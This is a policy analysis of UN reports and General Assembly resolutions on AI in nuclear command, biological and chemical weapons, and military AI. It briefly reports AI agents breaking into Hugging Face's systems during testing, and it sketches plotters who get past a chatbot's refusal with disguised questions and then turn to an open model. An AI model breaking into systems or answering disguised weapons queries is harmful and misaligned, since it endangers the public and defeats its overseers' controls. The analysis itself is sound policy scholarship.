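| Subject | July 2020 | July 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | Part of one sentence | Six paragraphs, shared with cyberattacks | Nothing |
| AI to detect nuclear forces | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| AI with biology | Nothing direct | Three paragraphs | Two paragraphs |
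| AI with chemistry | One sentence on "computational tools" | One paragraph | One paragraph |
| AI as an aid to verification | Nothing | Nothing | Two short passages |
| Generative AI | A remark on image generation | A paragraph of its own, and further mentions | Mentioned under biology and chemistry |

### Nuclear command

In 2020 the Secretary-General wrote that research into military uses of AI and autonomy, "including in nuclear weapon systems", had intensified. He did not say which systems he meant or what could go wrong with them. Two paragraphs later he warned that fast or hard-to-detect weapons leave an opponent less time to respond, and that more autonomy could make accidental escalation worse. Together, the two remarks raise the problem of AI in nuclear command, but he did not connect them.

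The 2024 report discusses AI and nuclear weapons at length, under the heading "Nuclear weapons, ICTs and artificial intelligence". (ICTs are information and communications technologies, the UN's usual term for computers and networks.) It first notes that the first nuclear weapons date from the early days of computing, when designers gave little thought to AI or network security. It then describes two dangers.

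One is an attack from outside, in which an intruder could feed false data into an early-warning system and cause a false alarm. AI could make such attacks more sophisticated. A state that doubted its own systems in wartime might feel compelled to use nuclear weapons before it lost control of them. Much of this argument is about hacking, and AI is secondary. The report referred readers to the 2021 edition for the risk that cyberattacks between nuclear-armed states could lead to escalation, so at least that part of the argument was three years old.

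The other danger comes from a state's own AI. The report described "autonomous control or pre-delegation to launch nuclear weapons" as possibly catastrophic. Pre-delegation here means giving a machine the authority to launch in advance. The report also identified risks in systems that only advise. Someone could corrupt a model's training data, or the model could reach a conclusion that nobody can explain, and leaders might then rely on false information. Even an accurate system could act at a speed that "can outpace human capacity" and leave leaders too little time to think in a crisis.

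This account describes the problem well in a few paragraphs, and better than anything in India's resolution. Keeping a human in charge of the launch only partly solves the problem if that human relies on a faulty warning. The drafters' preferred safeguard partly addresses this. They quoted a commitment by France, the United Kingdom and the United States to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, and "informing" extends the commitment to the stage before the decision.

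But the commitment came from a working paper for a 2022 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the drafters took their list of vulnerable parts of nuclear systems from a 2017 UNIDIR book. They did not say whether any nuclear-armed state was installing AI in its command system. Delegates would most have wanted to know this, but the UN has no means of finding out.

The reports also leave out the risk that AI could help an enemy locate nuclear forces. Missile submarines and truck-mounted missiles deter an attack because an enemy cannot be sure of finding them all. Software that combined satellite, radar and sonar data well enough to track them would weaken that deterrent, even if AI played no part in launch decisions. The 2024 report comes closest to this risk when it notes that AI could recognise targets from radar and satellite data, but that passage is about autonomous weapons.

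The July 2025 report no longer mentioned AI in nuclear command. It still covered other nuclear matters, including the 3D printing of parts for enrichment plants and an alleged test connected with nuclear weapons in orbit. The omission was probably editorial. The 2024 passage had been in the part on convergence, which the 2025 report replaced with one on cooperation. The material on AI, biology and chemistry could move to the chapter on those sciences, but the report had no chapter on nuclear weapons.

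The timing was unfortunate because the presidents of the United States and China had affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the kind of development the series is meant to cover. Mexico's consultations on the subject began the same month the 2025 report came out, and delegates preparing for them had to go back to the 2024 edition.

### Biology

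The biology pages of the 2020 report hardly mention AI. They raise concerns about gene editing and laboratory-made viruses, and state that advances in production had made a "less advanced skill set" enough to develop biological agents. The report mentions AI and synthetic biology together only once, in a remark that researchers in both fields publish much of their work.

By July 2024, the Secretary-General's report had a section called "Artificial intelligence and the life sciences". It said that AI could help find patterns in health data and speed up the search for drugs, but could also "reduce the cost and technical barriers to the development of biological weapons". It suggested that AI could help to design, make and spread harmful agents, possibly leading to "engineered pandemics".

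These are large claims, and most of them appear in a paragraph with no footnotes. The next paragraph, on protein design, cites a product page from the chipmaker Nvidia among its sources. The passage also does not separate what AI could already do from what it might do later. It gave a clear warning to delegates who were new to the idea, but they could not have used it to judge how urgent the problem was.

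The 2025 version is shorter and more useful. It distinguishes between two kinds of AI, which call for different policies. Biological design tools are specialised programs for working on proteins and other molecules. The report warns that these could help people develop agents that "evade traditional risk mitigation measures", particularly export controls. Control lists name known pathogens and toxins, so a new agent might not be on any of them. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, could help someone obtain materials and information and might lower "the expertise threshold". A government could respond to the first danger by revising its control lists, but that would do little to limit the help that language models could give.

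The drafters also noted that AI companies and national AI safety institutes had begun to assess these risks. They cited two studies from January 2024, one by the research organisation RAND and one by OpenAI, but left out the results. RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with a chatbot's help and those they wrote with the internet alone. OpenAI found at most a mild improvement in accuracy. Delegates should have been given both results, because they are reasons to doubt the lower threshold.

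However, the studies had tested models that were badly out of date by the summer of 2025. In May of that year, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent on 17 July, five days before the date on the UN report. UN documents need weeks for editing and translation, so the drafters could hardly have included OpenAI's decision and would have had little time to add Anthropic's. When delegates met in October, the report still described companies as making "preliminary assessments", although two of the largest had already acted on theirs.

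### Chemistry

The reports anticipated events only once, in chemistry. According to the July 2020 report, "computational tools to design molecules" had led to concern about new types of toxic chemical. The report did not call these tools AI. A footnote pointed out, however, that recent attacks had involved known agents, some of them very old.

In March 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that their drug-discovery model had generated about 40,000 candidates in under six hours when they set it to look for toxic molecules. Some were known nerve agents, and others were new molecules that the model predicted to be at least as toxic. The researchers made none of them, and producing a weapon takes much more than a list of molecules. But the experiment became the standard example in discussions of AI and chemical weapons, partly because it was easy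 to understand.

The Secretary-General did not mention the experiment in the 2024 or 2025 report, although it would have given sceptical delegates more concrete evidence than the word "concerns". The omission is odd because a Swiss conference series on advances in chemistry and biology had prompted the experiment, and the drafters had cited that series in 2020.

The Secretary-General's 2024 report shifted its focus from the design of chemicals to their production. It described laboratory robots that, guided by generative AI, could allow "non-specialists" to carry out complex chemistry, raising the possibility of "covert production of dangerous substances". The shift was sensible because making a substance is usually harder than designing it, but the robots were expensive and fairly rare.

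At a First Committee side event on 25 October 2024, representatives of five disarmament agencies discussed AI and weapons of mass destruction. According to C4ISRNET's *Leaders wrestle with a potent mix* (2024), one concern was that chatbots such as ChatGPT could make it easier for terrorists or rogue states to find instructions for making chemical weapons. Three months earlier, the Secretary-General had mentioned the misuse of language models to create "novel weapons" and, separately, the misuse of civilian AI for terrorism, but he had not described people using chatbots to help make existing weapons.

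The chemistry passage in the 2025 report adds language models, describing them as increasingly capable of complicated tasks, from planning the synthesis of a substance to running automated experiments. It is vaguer about the danger than the previous year's passage, concluding only that misuse "could present new challenges to preventing the development of chemical weapons". It no longer mentions non-specialists or covert production.

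### Generative AI

The 2020 report noted improvements in image generation but said that more general AI abilities were "arguably still not sophisticated enough" for many of the weapon uses that people imagined. That judgement was fair at the time but was soon outdated. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, four months after that year's report, so the July 2023 report was the first that could discuss it. By July 2024, the report had a separate paragraph on generative AI, which produces text, images or designs for molecules.

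The 2024 paragraph expressed particular concern about open-source models, which anyone can download and run, and acknowledged a trade-off between scientific openness and oversight. A footnote added that experts still disagreed about how much such models would help a malicious user. The three reports rarely stated uncertainty so plainly, and the biology section would have benefited from a similar note.

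### Verification and the work of the treaty bodies

The reports were slow to discuss how AI could help disarmament, although the series comes from a resolution that invites states to use science for that purpose. Neither the 2020 nor the 2024 report suggests that AI could be used to check treaty compliance. The reports do describe other technology as promising, such as tiny sensors that detect traces of gas.

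AI first came up in this area in 2025, in two chapters of that year's report. The chapter on digital technologies says that "pattern recognition, anomaly detection and rapid assessment" could help to identify and monitor nuclear facilities. That passage does not use the term AI, but software that searches thousands of satellite images for a hidden plant would almost certainly rely on it. The chapter on chemistry says that models which predict the properties of chemicals could improve "chemical forensics", which means tracing where a substance came from and how someone made it. The report says nothing comparable about biological weapons, where verification is weakest. It also does not discuss how often such software is wrong, although a false accusation by an inspectorate would be serious.

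The reports cover the institutions under the chemical and biological weapons conventions reasonably well, but include very little about their work on AI. In 2020 the Secretary-General described the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board of 25 scientists and noted that parties to the Biological Weapons Convention had been unable to agree on a similar body. In 2024 he reported that the parties had set up a working group in 2022 whose mandate included a scientific mechanism. In 2025 the group was still "working to establish" that mechanism. He did not name AI in any of these passages.

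The 2025 report leaves out the international conference on AI and the Chemical Weapons Convention that the OPCW and Morocco held in Rabat in October 2024. The series covers the OPCW's scientific advisers and new laboratory, but not its work on AI.

### Whether the reports made a difference

In 2020 the Secretary-General recommended annual reports as "a contribution to maintaining awareness" of new science and its effects on disarmament. By that modest standard, the reports were useful. Delegates could learn from them, but not from India's resolution, how a false warning might reach a president or why a list of banned pathogens might not stop a new one. A small mission with two or three diplomats for all of disarmament probably had few other sources as short and neutral.

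The series was a less dependable guide to the state of AI. The reports were often a year or more behind, and they rarely indicated how strong the evidence was. They are also hard to use as a continuous record because the general part changes between reports, so a delegate who read only the 2025 report might think the nuclear problem had gone away.

The July 2024 report's influence on later resolutions is harder to show. It pointed out that no UN process dealt with the responsible use of military AI, and five months later the Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI. But the resolution's sponsors, the Netherlands and the Republic of Korea, had been holding summits on the subject outside the UN since 2023, so they already knew about the gap. Mexico's 2025 resolution took up the nuclear dangers that the report had described a year earlier. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia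 Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* calls Mexico's resolution the Assembly's first attempt to address them. The report may have helped by making the subject familiar, but parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had already raised it in their own working papers, five of which the report cited.

India's own resolution took up none of the drafters' warnings about engineered pandemics or automated launch.

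The Secretary-General's advice on where to discuss these problems had little more success. Most UN disarmament bodies deal with one kind of weapon or technology at a time, which doesn't suit AI used in biology laboratories or missile-warning centres. In 2024 he recommended that states find forums to discuss the technologies together, and pointed to the Disarmament Commission, which had put emerging technologies on its agenda for 2024 to 2026. The Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters was meanwhile carrying out a two-year study of science and technology, which also considered how the disarmament bodies could anticipate changes in these fields (United Nations, 2025). In July 2025 the Secretary-General repeated his recommendation almost unchanged and added that combinations of technologies had "not received the same level of attention" as single ones.

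## The civilian AI resolutions of 2024 and their exclusion of military uses

In 2024, the General Assembly dealt with civilian and military AI separately, while the Secretary-General was advising states to discuss new technologies together. Its first two resolutions devoted to AI, one led by the United States in March and one led by China in July, covered only civilian uses. It addressed military AI in another resolution that December. None of the three clearly covers a civilian AI product that someone misuses to make a weapon.

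The March and July drafts went straight to the Plenary, under an agenda item on economic and social matters, without passing through any of the six committees. The First Committee's lack of involvement probably explains much of what the drafts leave out.

### The American resolution of March 2024

The first sponsors of the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) were the United States and 54 other countries, including Brazil, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and much of Europe. The text eventually had 123 co-sponsors, including China, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*. The Assembly adopted the text without a vote on 21 March as resolution 78/265.

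Most of the 13 operative paragraphs are about development. The Assembly resolved to "bridge the artificial intelligence and other digital divides" and called for funding, infrastructure and training for poorer countries. Its firmest language called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to those rights. It encouraged states to take 17 further measures, including promoting testing before release, ways for outsiders to report misuse, better security and labels on AI-generated content. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a note in an American international law journal, observes that the Assembly set goals and principles but created no rules and started no treaty process.

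The preamble limits the resolution to civilian AI by stating that, for its purposes, "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI "refers to artificial intelligence systems in the non-military domain". The Assembly did not define "non-military". In ARTICLE 19's *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development*, a group of civil society organisations objected that safety standards should apply to armies at least as much as to anyone else. They also complained that the Assembly had given no test for telling military from non-military AI, especially for dual-use systems. This second complaint is a good one, because a hospital and an army can use the same language model.

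The United States planned to address military AI separately, through a political declaration that it had drafted alone and for which it was collecting endorsements. 54 countries eventually backed it. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador, told the Assembly she hoped the talks behind resolution 78/265 would be a model for later talks on "responsible military use", as Mishra reported in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. Excluding military uses from the resolution surely made consensus easier.

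The resolution does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It comes closest in a preambular list of what "improper or malicious" AI could do. Nearly all the items concern development, inequality, discrimination, privacy or false information, but the list ends with "the potential risk for accidents and compound threats from malicious actors". This phrase is broad enough that it could cover both bioterrorism and ordinary online fraud.

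Neither the American nor the Chinese resolution mentions the biological danger, though both governments knew about it. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, from which the Americans took the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", dealt with it at length. Two days later the United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety. The declaration expressed particular concern about biotechnology.

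### The Chinese resolution of July 2024

China's draft resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), lists 28 sponsors, none of them Western. Only Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia had also been among the first sponsors of the American text. More than 140 states eventually sponsored China's text, the United States supported it, and the General Assembly adopted it by consensus on 1 July as resolution 78/311.

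Capacity-building, in UN language, means helping countries acquire skills and equipment. In 15 operative paragraphs, the Assembly encouraged richer states to share knowledge, train people and set up joint laboratories, and asked the Secretary-General to report on the difficulties developing countries face. It also called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", which brought the old dispute over access to technology into a text on civilian AI. On the day of adoption, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, argued that American policy fell short of this. The United States had just proposed to restrict investment in Chinese AI and computer chips.

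The Chinese resolution has a broader military exclusion than the American one. It concerns cooperation "in the non-military domain" and, as adopted by the General Assembly, "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes". The American exclusion depends on the kind of system, whereas the Chinese one also depends on how the system is used. A civilian model would therefore fall outside the Chinese resolution if an army used it for military purposes.

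However, neither limit clearly excludes terrorists. A private group that wants to poison a city is not a military, and it would most likely use a civilian AI product. The Assembly could have named biological misuse in both resolutions and still excluded military uses.

The General Assembly said even less about misuse in China's resolution than it had in March. It stated that malicious use of AI "could pose potential risks and challenges" and that open models have "potential risks", which it did not specify. But Fu told reporters that the military side of AI was also very important, and that China broadly supported a plan for a separate resolution on it.

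### The scientific panel and the global dialogue

In September 2024, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on technology annexed to the Pact for the Future. They promised to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments on how to govern it. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) reports that negotiators largely left the use of civilian AI as a weapon out of the talks because military AI was beyond their scope. So they applied the exclusion more broadly than its wording required.

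Negotiators then tightened the wording of the exclusion of military uses when they set up the two bodies. The UN General Assembly's draft terms of reference of June 2025 mentioned the exclusion only in describing the compact as a set of commitments for "the non-military domain". The next draft took the language of the Chinese resolution and applied it to the resolution being negotiated. By 17 July, the fourth revision had extended the exclusion to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue".

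The exclusion of military uses remained in the final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025 as resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They assess existing research and publish an annual report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and shorter briefs when they see a need. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for up to two days a year. Its seven assigned topics range from human rights to open-source software and do not include weapons, though a delegate could raise biological misuse under "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI.

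The Assembly approved the panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). Ukraine objected to a Russian member. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach" and said that the UN should not dictate AI governance. She also criticised the selection process as opaque.

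Two years earlier, Thomas-Greenfield had praised all 193 members for having "chosen to govern artificial intelligence rather than let it govern us". A new US administration had since taken office. The United States was nearly alone, as its allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, along with Russia and China.

### Whether the panel or the dialogue has taken up weapons

In its first report, published on 1 July 2026, the panel warned that people could exploit AI for fraud, cyberattacks and "biological threats", according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said there was no scientific guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophe, "either on its own or due to malicious users" (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The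 panel evidently regards the misuse of civilian products as part of its remit, and the wording of its mandate supports that reading.

Weapons are a small part of the work of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its *Preliminary Report* covers seven areas, one of which combines security and the environment. In September 2026 the panel published its first thematic brief, on loss of human control, about AI agents that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents. The panel's announcement of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), notes that AI safety may be becoming "a matter of collective security". At the UN that phrase usually refers to the work of the Security Council, so the panel went somewhat beyond its civilian remit by using it.

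Using AI in nuclear command, by contrast, is a military purpose by any definition. The UN's best-qualified group of AI scientists is therefore not allowed to assess it, including whether a model could misread a missile warning. The group can study some of the same problems in civilian systems, such as models that give confident wrong answers.

The dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegates had the panel's warning about biological threats before them, though it is unclear whether any government took it up. The next session is due in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must first consult governments on priorities for international AI governance, and a state that wants biological misuse on the agenda would probably find it easiest to propose it during those consultations.

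### The Russian draft of November 2026

The consensus on civilian AI broke down over a Russian draft about the first year of the panel and the dialogue. The Second Committee approved it in late November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions by the UN's own count. РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), a report from a Russian legal news agency, gives 42 abstentions. On either count, fewer than half of the states taking part voted in favour, but the draft passed because abstentions do not count against a text.

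The resolution affirms the UN's central role in discussions of AI and calls for technology transfer, "digital sovereignty" and help for developing countries. The United States objected that it favoured particular technologies and approaches. According to EconoTimes, Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had properly discussed it. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Mexico voted in favour but still asked states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies.

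Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, replied that his delegation had already removed the most disputed passages. Critics had accused it of creating parallel negotiations, quoting selectively from the dialogue's summary and paying too much attention to open-source technology. He denied wanting to split the consensus and said opponents did not want the Assembly to endorse aid for developing countries or concern about a few companies and states controlling the technology. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from Russian state media, also reports his charge that Western states were using pretexts to delay decisions. Cuba defended the draft, saying that developing countries needed a real part in making the rules.

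Both sides had a point. Poorer countries do depend on a few foreign companies for advanced AI, and a government could reasonably want the Assembly to say so. But the text was meant to support two new bodies, and a divided vote was a poor way to settle those bodies' priorities. The Plenary was due to vote in December.

None of the reported objections concerned weapons. The argument over open-source models came closest, because a developer that publishes a model can no longer refuse dangerous requests. Publication also helps universities that cannot afford a commercial model, and the Committee apparently treated the issue as one of access and fair competition.

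### A civilian chatbot and a biological weapon

Suppose five people with no government backing want to make a biological weapon. They ask a commercial chatbot for help, disguising their questions as coursework. When it refuses, they download an open model and ask it the same questions.

The danger is now plausible. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of outside experts, found that AI systems can lower "existing expertise barriers" by combining published information and tailoring advice, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The report also noted that several major developers had added safeguards to new systems in 2025. In this case, those safeguards would stop the group at its first chatbot but might not stop it at its second.

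Resolution 78/265 is the most relevant to the biological misuse of civilian AI models. The Assembly encouraged, but did not require, governments to see that developers test systems before release, reduce risks and let outsiders report misuse. These measures are sensible against biological misuse too, but the resolution does not say what developers should test for. A government could fairly claim to have followed it even if its companies checked for racial bias and leaks of private data but never tested whether their systems give advice on pathogens.

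The Chinese text adds only a suggestion that states "consider the benefits and risks" of open-source AI as its use grows. Resolution 79/325 lets the panel describe the danger but not tell governments what to do about it. In the First Committee, the resolution on military AI does not cover five private citizens with a laptop, and India's resolution asks states only to stay alert to new technology in general.

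Boulanin and colleagues found the same division between civilian and military AI in wider diplomacy. Talks on autonomous weapons and the summits on military AI had stayed "laser-focused" on armed forces, while the civilian talks avoided security. Their study was part of an EU-funded project run jointly by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, so the UN's disarmament staff were already working on civilian AI while the Assembly kept the two subjects apart. After consulting more than 200 experts, they concluded that companies could not manage the problem alone. The biggest companies routinely took precautions against misuse, though unevenly. Smaller ones commonly said that dual-use concerns were rarely a priority, which matters because a group planning an attack needs only one careless supplier.

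### The case that existing law is enough

Many lawyers would say there is no gap, and they have a strong argument. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents for hostile purposes "whatever their origin or method of production", so a pathogen made with a chatbot's advice is as illegal as one from a state laboratory. Under Article IV, each party must also "prohibit and prevent" such work on its territory, including by private individuals. If the group wanted a toxin such as ricin, the Chemical Weapons Convention would also apply, and it requires its parties to pass criminal laws.

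Security Council resolution 1540 goes further, because it also binds states outside the conventions. Governments must outlaw any attempt by a non-state actor to develop or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and any assistance or financing for such an attempt, regardless of the tools involved. On this view, a new resolution about AI would add nothing binding and might even do harm by giving the impression that the existing rules do not cover new methods.

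This argument is right about the five plotters. They are committing a crime in any state that has carried out its obligations, and the police can arrest them without a UN resolution on chatbots.

Resolution 1540 is much weaker on the companies that supply the models. Laws against assisting a weapons plot usually require the helper to know about the plot, and a developer does not know about it when its chatbot answers a disguised question. The resolution also requires controls on sensitive "technology", but defines the term largely by reference to treaties, supplier arrangements and national control lists. The Australia Group's lists, the main ones for biology, exempt information that is already public. According to the AI safety report, however, a model can help by combining and explaining public information. A government could therefore comply fully with its export controls without restricting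 the chatbot.

The treaties also do not settle which government should act when the developer is in one country and the plotters are in another. Article IV most clearly binds the state where the plotters work, but that state may have no authority over the developer. The developer's state has that authority, but nobody is making a weapon in its territory. That state could argue that its duty to prevent assistance does not require it to test every model before release, and no treaty text plainly contradicts this argument.

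The law therefore forbids the weapon but does not specify how much a state must do to stop AI from helping someone make it. Clarifying this would not require a new treaty. A Security Council committee already collects national reports on how states carry out resolution 1540, and its mandate runs until 2032. The committee could ask governments what they require of AI developers, and the Assembly could encourage them to answer.

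## The first resolution on AI in the military domain, December 2024

On 24 December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on the military uses of AI, which its two earlier resolutions on civilian AI had not covered. The resolution grew out of conferences that the Netherlands and South Korea had started outside the UN. It is the broadest statement on military AI that nearly all states have supported, but it does not mention nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

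### The conferences in The Hague and Seoul

The Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a short "call to action" on using military AI responsibly. The organisers did not invite Russia, which had invaded Ukraine a year earlier. Regional meetings followed in Singapore, Türkiye, Kenya and Chile, and South Korea hosted a second summit in Seoul in September 2024. About 60 governments endorsed that summit's Blueprint for Action, but China, which attended, did not.

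The UN draft followed five weeks later. All four hosts of the regional meetings were among its 22 original sponsors, so the summits had evidently built much of the coalition. But a summit document commits only the governments that endorse it, and more than half the UN's members had not done so. South Korea's delegate told the First Committee that the two countries had brought the subject to the UN to involve many more states in the discussion, according to the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

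### The separate resolutions on autonomous weapons

By then the Assembly had already adopted a resolution on one military use of AI, lethal autonomous weapons systems. Austria and a group of other states brought it to the First Committee in 2023, after nearly ten years of talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had produced no treaty. The Committee approved the text by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against, and China, Israel and Türkiye were among those that abstained, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023).

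| Resolution | Committee vote | Main step |
|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 164–5–8 | A report by the Secretary-General with states' views |
| 79/62 (2024) | 161–3–13 | Informal consultations in New York, open to all states |
| 80/57 (2025) | 156–5–8 | A call to finish the "elements" of a possible agreement in Geneva |

According to the UN's *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*, the Assembly said in the 2024 text that international humanitarian, human rights and criminal law applies to autonomous weapons, and that states must not use any weapon they cannot use lawfully. The Assembly also arranged consultations, which 96 states attended in May 2025. The 2025 resolution only encouraged "further exchanges". In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, called it "extremely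 disappointing" that the Assembly had still not started negotiations.

Acheson (2024), in *From the Ashes of the First Committee*, blamed heavily armed states for weakening the 2024 plan for consultations. Ray Acheson runs Reaching Critical Will and is hardly a neutral observer, but the outcome fits that account, since the New York talks were informal and had no power to negotiate.

In all three resolutions the Assembly treated autonomous weapons as a matter for a treaty on conventional weapons, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that swarms of them could be weapons of mass destruction. The subject is also too narrow to cover the nuclear risks of AI. Software used to warn a president of incoming missiles does not select or attack a target, so it falls outside any usual definition of an autonomous weapon.

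The Dutch and South Korean draft could cover such software, but its sponsors deliberately kept it separate from the other text. They acknowledged the "ongoing and valuable work" of the Geneva experts, called for the two discussions to complement each other, and asked for states' views "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". The text does not give their reasons, but two seem likely. Logistics, intelligence and decision support are much larger fields than autonomous weapons and had no UN forum of their own. The two groups of sponsors also had different aims. Austria's group was working towards a treaty, which the United States opposed, whereas the military AI draft did not commit states to one. Only five of its 22 original sponsors (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, the Philippines and Switzerland) also tabled the autonomous weapons text a year later, and the Netherlands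 and South Korea were not among them.

### What the Assembly adopted

The resolution has 18 preambular and nine operative paragraphs, and the first of each is about law. The Assembly affirmed that international law, including the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law, "applies to matters governed by it" throughout the life cycle of military AI. The phrase is slightly circular, since law always applies to the matters it governs. It was probably meant to reassure governments that they were not accepting new obligations.

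The Assembly listed the stages of the "life cycle" from "pre-design" through testing, sale and use to decommissioning. Much of the law of war concerns how armies use a weapon, but some rules apply earlier. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, covers development, so a military laboratory that used AI to design a biological weapon would be breaking the law before anybody released a pathogen. The resolution does not mention the convention, but it supports applying the law at these early stages.

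The second preambular paragraph describes "responsible application" of AI as human-centric, accountable, safe, secure, trustworthy and in compliance with international law. The third paragraph excludes civilian AI, including the misuse of commercial chatbots, although the resolution might cover a terrorist who steals an AI model from an army.

In the next few paragraphs, which are more general, the Assembly noted that states were building AI into weapons and support systems, and that this could affect "arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation". It also mentioned possible benefits, such as better protection of civilians.

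The eighth preambular paragraph contains the list of risks:

- **An arms race.** States might deploy systems early for fear that a rival will do so first.
- **Miscalculation.** Commanders might act on a machine's mistake, or misread what an opponent's machine is doing.
- **A lower threshold for conflict, and escalation.** Leaders might go to war more readily if machines take some of the risk, and a fast system could widen a clash before anyone intervenes.
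- **Proliferation to non-state actors.** Armed groups might obtain the technology.

The Assembly added the effects of biased data on gender, race and age. "Miscalculation" and "escalation" are common terms in nuclear diplomacy. In a separate resolution on nuclear disarmament that year, the Assembly asked states to reduce the risk that nuclear weapons would be used through "miscalculation, misperception, miscommunication or accidents". The AI resolution does not connect the words to any particular weapon. Its whole list closely resembles the one in the 2024 text on autonomous weapons, so "proliferation" most likely means the spread of military AI itself.

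The ninth paragraph comes closest to addressing nuclear command. In it the Assembly recognised the need for safeguards, "including measures that relate to human judgment and control over the use of force". This wording covers any use of force, from firing a rifle to launching a nuclear weapon, but measures that "relate to" human control need not ensure it.

Most of the remaining preamble refers to other forums and documents, two of which deal with weapons of mass destruction. The Assembly took note of the Secretary-General's July 2024 report, which had discussed false missile warnings and AI-designed pathogens. It also noted the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, at which Guterres had warned about combining AI with nuclear weapons and biotechnology. The resolution does not repeat any of this discussion of weapons of mass destruction.

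The Assembly asked little of governments in the operative part. In paragraphs 2 to 5 it encouraged them to address the opportunities and risks of military AI, assess the implications and hold exchanges, and encouraged UN bodies to spread knowledge with voluntary funding. The strongest verb it addressed to states, "calls upon", is in paragraph 6 and concerns voluntary help for developing countries. In paragraph 7 it invited states' views for the Secretary-General's report, which was also to include a catalogue of "existing and emerging normative proposals", meaning suggested rules. In paragraph 8 it invited views from the Red Cross, scientists, companies and campaigners. Neither paragraph 7 nor paragraph 8 barred governments from writing about nuclear weapons, and several did so in 2025.

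### Why the text does not mention weapons of mass destruction

The UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain and implications for peace* (2024) does not contain the words "nuclear", "biological", "chemical" or "mass destruction". The draft of 16 October has the same wording as the final text, so nobody removed them during the session. If the sponsors ever considered a sentence with any of these words, they dropped it in informal talks before they tabled the draft.

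In the Seoul blueprint, the two governments that proposed the UN draft, along with their partners, had stressed the need to keep AI from contributing to the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, including by terrorist groups. They had also called it especially crucial to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither point appeared in the UN draft a month later, and ignorance or oversight is unlikely to explain the omission.

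The United States had made a similar cut a year before. The first version of its political declaration on military AI, announced at the Hague summit in February 2023, included a commitment to human control over nuclear decisions. In November 2023 it issued a revised version for other states to endorse, without that commitment. It may have dropped the commitment as irrelevant to most of the governments it was approaching, which had no nuclear weapons.

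None of the sponsors publicly explained the omission, so the reason has to be inferred. The most plausible one is that they wanted the votes of China and other nuclear-armed states that had not made the commitment. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had accepted it in 2022, and all three sponsored the draft. China had declined to endorse the Seoul document that contained it, and no Chinese leader had publicly accepted it when the First Committee voted on 6 November. Xi Jinping did so ten days later, in his meeting with Biden, after the Committee had finished with the text. The Plenary could still have amended the draft, but reopening it would have put a very large majority at risk.

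The sponsors probably left out biological and chemical weapons for a different reason. Nearly every state has renounced these weapons, so they have no lawful place in the military domain. A resolution about using AI "responsibly" in that domain could mention them only as crimes or as another state's violations. The misuse that worried most experts, by private groups with civilian software, was outside the resolution's scope. The sponsors could still have included a sentence on these weapons, but it had no obvious place in the text.

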